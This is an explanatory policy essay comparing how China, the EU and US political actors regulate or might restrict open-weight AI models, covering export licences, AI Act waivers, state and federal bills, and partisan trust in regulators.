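The effect on open releases depends on how automatic the licences are. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, notes that China has no established procedure for granting automatic licences for technology. For imported goods, they usually take ten working days. He expects open releases to continue, because the ministry seems more interested in monitoring them than in obstructing them. But the licences would let the ministry delay or block a release, and in 2025 it disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing ordinary export licences slowly.

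A model would need a licence if it met any one of the draft's criteria for training, size or ranking. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 training operations by October 20, but four had passed two trillion parameters (weights): Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models. The top-ten criterion is much vaguer, because a model could qualify on overall performance, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify which ranking counts.

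The exemption for published technology gives developers a reason to publish before the rule becomes final. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system that makes models run faster. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the draft, which also covers technology for speeding up top models, but nobody can be sure.

The prohibited list is a more serious threat to open models. It includes AI technology that can generate malicious code and adapt it to evade defences, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ministry has not offered automatic licences for anything on this list. If the ministry decided that the list covered a general-purpose model that was very good at hacking, the developer could not publish the weights.

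Since October 16, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that exporting includes licensing a model's weights to foreigners. It is less clear whether it includes posting weights for anyone to download. The registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the wider controls as a proposal.

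### Alibaba's changes of mind

Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. The Chinese government probably did not order this, though outsiders often suspect an order when a Chinese company keeps a model closed. An order would likely have covered other Chinese companies too, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot continued to publish their best models.

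Webster thinks Alibaba most likely had commercial reasons for moving away from open weights. It runs a large cloud business, so it has the computers to serve customers itself and can sell them other services once they sign up. Alibaba then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8 Max and, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from companies that host the model. It had published those weights by mid-August, even though it had taken part in the commerce ministry's talks.

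Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship model closed after the October proposal is harder to explain. Alibaba had already closed one model for profit and could easily have done so again, but by then it also faced a draft rule and a duty to register. Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against a general order to stop publishing models. It does not rule out private pressure over particular abilities, since that model is weaker at offensive hacking. A state order would be much more likely if several companies with different businesses closed their best models in the same month.

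### What the EU's AI Act waives for open models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based, and waives some of those duties for open models. It does not require developers to get permission before publishing a model.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model below the systemic-risk threshold | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
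| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

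To qualify for the waivers, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3 would therefore probably not qualify, even though anyone can download its weights, because its licence requires large hosts to make a deal with Moonshot. DeepSeek V4 has a better chance because its MIT licence has almost no conditions.

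The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

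A common way to estimate the operations is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026). It would therefore cross the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, which is plausible, since Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, the figure in China's draft.

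ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations, about twice the European threshold but a fifth of the Chinese one. China's separate threshold of two trillion parameters still covers K3, because it counts every parameter, including those the model is not using at a given moment.

### France, Mistral and the bargain of 2023

The waivers came out of a dispute that almost stopped the rules for general-purpose models from being adopted. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", the general-purpose models on which companies build products. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first with no penalties for violations.

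Mistral, then a few months old, was France's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also campaigned against strict rules. Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, to protect.

In December the negotiators agreed on light duties for most models, waivers for open ones, and stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. France did not get everything it wanted, and President Macron complained days later that Europe was regulating more strictly than its competitors. In February 2024, Mistral released its flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because Mistral's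 supporters had presented it as an independent European champion of open models. Mistral has since resumed publishing the weights of leading models.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

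The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The order could end access to a closed model in Europe, but it would not remove copies of an open one. A Chinese startup with no staff or money in Europe might ignore a fine, so the Commission would have more influence over European companies that host the startup's models.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to soften the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. It did not propose to change the waivers for open models or the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can adjust that threshold without a new law, and may need to as ordinary models become larger.

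### How both compare with the security and rivalry views

A government that cares most about security should regulate every sufficiently dangerous model, whoever made it. The EU comes closest to this, because it withdraws the waivers when a model poses systemic risk and treats American, Chinese and European developers alike. But the French campaign for Mistral shows that rivalry influenced how strict the rules became. Europeans also have a strategic reason to keep open models available. 周, a Chinese commentator, says Europe is using various models, including Chinese open ones, to avoid depending on a single American supplier.

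China's draft reflects both motives. The ban on exporting tools for attacking critical infrastructure fits the security motive. The limits based on size and ranking fit it less well, because a model could be among the ten most used in the world without being dangerous. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

Rivalry can therefore push a government towards restriction as well as openness. The draft would let Beijing switch between the two without changing the rule again. It could grant automatic licences now and delay one later.

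### What might change if China took the lead

A government has less to lose from open models if its country's AI companies are behind. OpenAI and Anthropic learn little from the weights of a model weaker than their own, and the company that publishes such a model gives up little income. China's record and France's support for Mistral both fit this explanation. But three governments are too few to establish a pattern, and the American government also encourages open models although its companies lead, perhaps because they lead only in closed models.

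China's releases still pose a risk even though they trail the best American models, because criminals can download the best Chinese models but not the best American ones. In Raschka's December count, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the frontier than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China had stopped publishing, attackers who relied on open models would have lost about three months of progress. Beijing could therefore already reduce misuse by restricting releases, but has so far mostly chosen not to.

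If Chinese models took the lead, American companies could learn from the published weights, Chinese companies could charge more for access, and officials could no longer rely on Americans to discover new dangers first. If chips remained scarce, Chinese companies would still have a reason to let others run their models. The top-ten criterion already in the October draft would cover more Chinese models as they rose in the rankings.

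The government may have to decide before then how to handle a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In July a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have one by the end of 2026, and IAPS, an American think tank, estimated February 2027, according to ChinaTalk. Sheehan expects regulators to add hacking tests to the existing political ones. He thinks that if a Chinese model suddenly reached Mythos's level, the government would first use it to protect its own systems and critical infrastructure, then give it to selected companies, and eventually allow the release of the weights. Kevin Xu of Interconnected also expects a delay while banks and operators of public infrastructure fix their systems.

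## How the politics of those in power changes the answer

China's Communist Party does not have to win elections, so officials in Beijing can write an export rule knowing roughly who will apply it. In the United States, a power that one party creates usually passes to the other within a few years. Many Americans therefore judge a proposal to control AI partly by who would be in charge.

Officials' politics can change how they use a power. Biden signed the TikTok law, for example, and Trump declined to enforce it. Politics can also change how people judge a power, even when officials keep using it the same way.

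Suppose an agency blocks five models a year, whichever party holds the White House. Suppose also that 30 per cent of voters call this an abuse when their own party is in power, and 60 per cent when the other party is. After the White House changes hands, complaints double among the losing party's voters and halve among the winning party's. Someone who mostly hears from the losing side will conclude that the agency has become much more aggressive, although it still blocks five models a year. Finding out whether the agency has changed requires comparing its orders to see which models it blocked, under which law and on what evidence.

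### What conservatives feared under Biden

The best-known account of what Biden's officials supposedly planned comes from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups. In interviews after the 2024 election, he said senior White House staff had told him in May 2024 that two or three large companies would develop AI under close government control, with no place for startups. When he objected that nobody could keep the mathematics secret, he said, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do something similar again.

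In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein put this account to Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and remembered talking about startups and competition. He said he would not have described the conversation as Andreessen did, and he pointed to the Biden administration's efforts to promote competition.

The administration's actions on open models support Buchanan. Two months after the meetings Andreessen describes, NTIA advised against restricting open weights, and the export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights. But Andreessen was describing plans for a second Biden term, which never came, so the record cannot prove him wrong.

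Some of what Andreessen feared happened under Trump, whom he had supported. In June 2026 the Commerce Department chose which organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved users. Startups could still publish their own models, so this was far from the system he had described.

JD Vance worried more about political bias. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founders. The next month Vance, then a senator, wrote on X that one of the biggest risks of AI was a partisan group using it to spread left-wing bias, and that "the solution is open source". He also made the capture argument, as he suspected that large technology companies wanted regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

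Open weights are a fairly good remedy for bias, because a user who dislikes a model's politics can retrain it or choose another. But no regulator had told Google to produce the pictures in Vance's example. The example was about a company's power over its own model, which can be a problem even in a country with no AI regulator.

### What critics fear under Trump

Critics of the Trump administration fear that it will use its powers to punish companies it dislikes. Their main example is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems.

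The Pentagon could have bought from another company, but the label also put pressure on other military contractors to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

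The administration's defenders argue that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide how they use its product. That is a good reason not to buy from Anthropic, but it hardly justifies treating the company as a possible saboteur.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security used a similar power to ban DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Someone who approves of one action and condemns the other may be judging by party or by differences between the cases. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, while the dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms.

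Critics also cite Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025 on the same day he published his AI Action Plan. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts a model's answers. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into those answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily find out about them. A company that breaks these terms may lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

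The order covers only what the government buys, and it cautions against regulating models in the private market. Critics reply that officials decide what counts as neutral, and that a company is unlikely to train a separate model for the government. If companies use the same model for everyone, the order could change the answers everyone gets, much as export rules once gave Americans weak encryption. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had made a very similar complaint about Biden's AI order, accusing it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

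The pressure on Apple to remove ICEBlock adds to these critics' concerns. In all three cases, this administration used its influence against companies or apps it disliked, so partisan suspicion alone does not explain the fear. But none of the cases involved an open model, so they do not show that the administration wants to restrict open weights, which it has mostly defended.

### California's Democrats disagree

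Party does not reliably predict AI policy. In 2024, California's Democratic-controlled legislature passed SB 1047, a strict AI bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess its risks and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and allowed the state attorney general to sue developers.

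An early version of California's SB 1047 alarmed open developers because it required them to be able to shut down their models, including copies on other people's machines. State Senator Scott Wiener narrowed this duty to copies the developer controls. But the original developer still had to guard against harm from modified versions, unless someone had spent more than $10 million on the modification and so become responsible for it. Anyone could remove a model's safeguards for much less than that, so the developer of a very dangerous open model might have been unable to publish it legally.

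Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who was supporting Trump's campaign, backed it. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill chose which models to cover by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

State lawmakers then turned to milder bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that proposals in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability. All three would require large developers to publish their safety plans. Newsom signed California's version, SB 53, in September 2025.

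In November 2026 Newsom's administration proposed a stronger measure. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials would be able to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would apply while a court reviewed it. The proposal is a recommendation that the legislature would have to approve. Newsom's party was the same in 2024 and 2026, so something else must explain the change, likely the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

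Republicans disagree among themselves about state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered "onerous" and to consider withholding money from states that had them. According to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order could not block states, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also criticised the administration. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he opposes a three-year federal ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

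### Where the parties agree in Washington

A Republican helped write one of the most explicit limits on open models proposed in Congress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers who refused could not release their models and would face steep daily fines. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system".

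Members of both parties have also supported curbs on Chinese models. The bill from Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota would keep those models off government devices. In July, Democrats and Republicans in both chambers introduced another bill, to help AI companies share information about foreign distillation. Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it in the Senate (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). New York, Tennessee and Virginia, whose politics differ widely, all keep DeepSeek off government devices.

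Gottheimer's separate bill on testing, which he introduced with the New York Republican Mike Lawler on November 10, also covers American developers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA's review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

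Policy can also change a great deal without an election, as the Trump administration's record shows. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws, until Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By July, arguments over Kimi K3 had split the administration into many camps.

An official's party therefore does not reliably predict whether they will want to restrict open models. It better predicts whether they will want states to be free to pass stronger laws, although DeSantis and Fiefia are exceptions.

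### What surveys can and cannot tell

Polls suggest that Republicans and Democrats are similarly worried about AI but differ in how much they trust those who would regulate it. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In another Pew survey that year, of about 3,600 adults, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats.

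Trump was president at the time, so the 18-point gap is consistent with people trusting regulators from their own party, though Republicans might have given the same answer under Biden. Answers to Pew's long-running question about trust in the federal government make that less likely. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted Washington to do what is right at least most of the time fell from 35 to 9 per cent among Democrats and rose from 11 to 26 per cent among Republicans.

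Polls on government surveillance, though not about AI, give better evidence of how people judge a specific power. In January 2006, under President Bush, 75 per cent of Republicans and 37 per cent of Democrats accepted the NSA's monitoring of suspected terrorists' calls and emails without court approval. In June 2013, under President Obama, 52 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats accepted the NSA's collection of phone records under secret court orders, according to a Pew and *Washington Post* poll of 1,004 adults.

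| | Under Bush, 2006 | Under Obama, 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans who found it acceptable | 75% | 52% | −23 points |
| Democrats who found it acceptable | 37% | 64% | +27 points |

The two questions described different programmes, so the changes don't measure partisanship exactly. But the two parties moved in opposite directions, and a difference in the programmes would probably have moved both in the same direction.

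Experiments can rule out such differences by describing the same policy to everyone and changing only who supports it. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers did this in *On the Misplaced Politics of Behavioural Policy Interventions* (2017), which asked Americans about "nudges", such as enrolling people in a scheme by default. People found nudges in general more acceptable when the example served a goal they shared or came from a president they supported. Without political examples, liberals and conservatives judged nudges similarly.

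Partisanship only partly explains how people judge such powers. In *No Blank Check* (2022), the political scientists Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski argue that many Americans dislike presidents acting alone even when they like the president. The evidence from surveillance and nudges may also apply poorly to open models, which most voters have probably never thought about. To test this, researchers could give all participants the same description of a rule on publishing weights, then tell half that a Democratic official would enforce it and the other half that a Republican would.

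### What the midterms change

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They take control of both chambers in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That gives Congress a reason to act on AI, but it is little evidence of how voters view open models. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about the data centres themselves and their electricity bills.

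Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. If every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. They would need four Republican senators even to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The president could also sign an AI law and then enforce it weakly, as happened with TikTok.

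Democrats will gain most from the powers they can use without the president. Committee chairs can subpoena documents, such as the unpublished testing framework that exempts open models and the evidence behind the June order against Anthropic. The Senate can reject Trump's nominees to run agencies. Democrats can also add AI rules to the spending and defence bills that the president needs.

Even so, Democrats have not agreed on how to organise their work on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and may pass state laws before Congress acts.

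The election has also come at a bad time for Nvidia, the richest defender of open models. One of its customers, Megaspeed, may have passed Nvidia chips to China. Congress is likely to tighten the rules on chips in response, and Nvidia's arguments for open weights may persuade fewer members than they did in July.

### Who could block a model under the new bills

Three bills from the weeks after the election would give the Commerce Department a new AI regulator and let the government block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, to be the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. A model would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company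 increased its models' abilities.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to assess models, while under SAFE the government would test them itself.

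The July version of FRONTIER has the most detailed limits on the government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

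That version would cover open models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying", and releasing weights is among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. The emergency power would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their developer's revenue, which would close the gap for low-spending developers in Anthropic's proposal. But Kimi K3 was trained with less compute than that, so the bill would not have covered it.

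The table adds two older bills for comparison. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026. The bill's sponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, will join his party's House leadership in January.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who could stop a model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Two Democrats and a Republican | The commerce secretary | Not mentioned in the sponsors' November announcement |
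| MONITOR Act | A Democrat | The new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Not mentioned in Hashim and colleagues' comparison |
| FRONTIER Act | A Republican and a Democrat in July; the Democrat alone in the revision | The commerce secretary, by temporary order | Covered in the July text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A Democrat and a Republican | The Department of Homeland Security | A new free release would probably escape, because a system must have earned $500 million in the previous year |
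| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A Republican and a Democrat | Nobody case by case, but a developer that refuses testing may not release its model | Covered explicitly |

A rule requiring approval before "release" would normally cover publishing a model's weights. Unless SAFE and MONITOR exempt open models, as the White House framework does, they could stop an American company from publishing one. They might also keep American cloud companies from offering Moonshot's models, depending on how the final texts define release.

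The election affected FRONTIER. The July version, led by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have barred states from adding their own duties in the areas it covered. Trahan's November 19 revision would let states keep stronger laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place.

The bills' sponsors would also give power to an administration that most of them oppose. In the July version of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary appoints the new regulator, and until 2029 that secretary will be Howard Lutnick or another Trump appointee. SAFE would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. If Trump signed it in March 2027, the safety standards would arrive in September 2028, four months before the next president took office.

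### Judging a power as if an opponent will hold it

Nobody knows who will hold a power in five years, so an old piece of advice is to judge it as if an opponent will hold it. Following that advice, a conservative who trusts Lutnick to block models would imagine a Democrat's appointee having the same authority, and a Democrat who wants a licensing agency would imagine Hegseth's allies running it.

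The argument can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the chance that the officials in charge will use a power well, *G* the good it does if they do, and *H* the harm if they abuse it. Its expected value is

*q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *H*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unlimited power to block models does 10 units of good under careful leaders and 15 units of harm under bad ones. Time limits and court review might reduce the good to 8 and the harm to 4.

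| Chance that officials use the power well | Unlimited power | Limited power |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, for someone who trusts them | +7.5 | +6.8 |
| 50% | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| 10%, for someone who distrusts them | −12.5 | −2.8 |

The limits take very little away from people who trust those in power, and they give a great deal of protection to people who don't. Anyone who expects to be in each position at different times should therefore accept them. This is an argument for hearings, deadlines and written findings like those in FRONTIER, and against secret letters to single companies.

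Anthropic, which the government had acted against twice in 2026, has proposed tighter limits on the government's power to halt models. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

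People who want regulation have a good reply to the argument about opponents. If the government has no power to block a model, the companies decide, and their executives may be opponents too. Voters cannot remove these executives, who can also change their minds, as Zuckerberg did about publishing Meta's best models. Huang's conduct led Senator Elizabeth Warren to say that he "cannot be trusted" to operate without regulation. Rep. Sara Jacobs applies the principle to every industry, saying "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

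In the example, the limited government power should therefore be compared with leaving everything to companies, not with zero. If leaving everything to companies has a value of −3, even the distrustful person should slightly prefer the government power, at −2.8. If it has a value of −1, that person should prefer the companies. Either way, an advocate of leaving AI alone has to judge the companies as sceptically as the officials.

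Open weights complicate both sides of this argument. They take power away from officials and executives, which is why Vance recommended them as a remedy for bias. But they also give a model's dangerous abilities to anyone who downloads it, so a person who assumes the worst about whoever holds a power has to consider criminals and hostile governments too.

Some limits on officials carry more risk when a model's weights can be published. If a judge takes a month to rule on a closed model, the government can still have it switched off afterwards, but if the developer publishes the weights during that month, the ruling comes too late. Under California's proposal, an order would take effect at once and a court would review it later. That would avoid this problem, but it would also let an official acting in bad faith hold up a release until a judge intervened.
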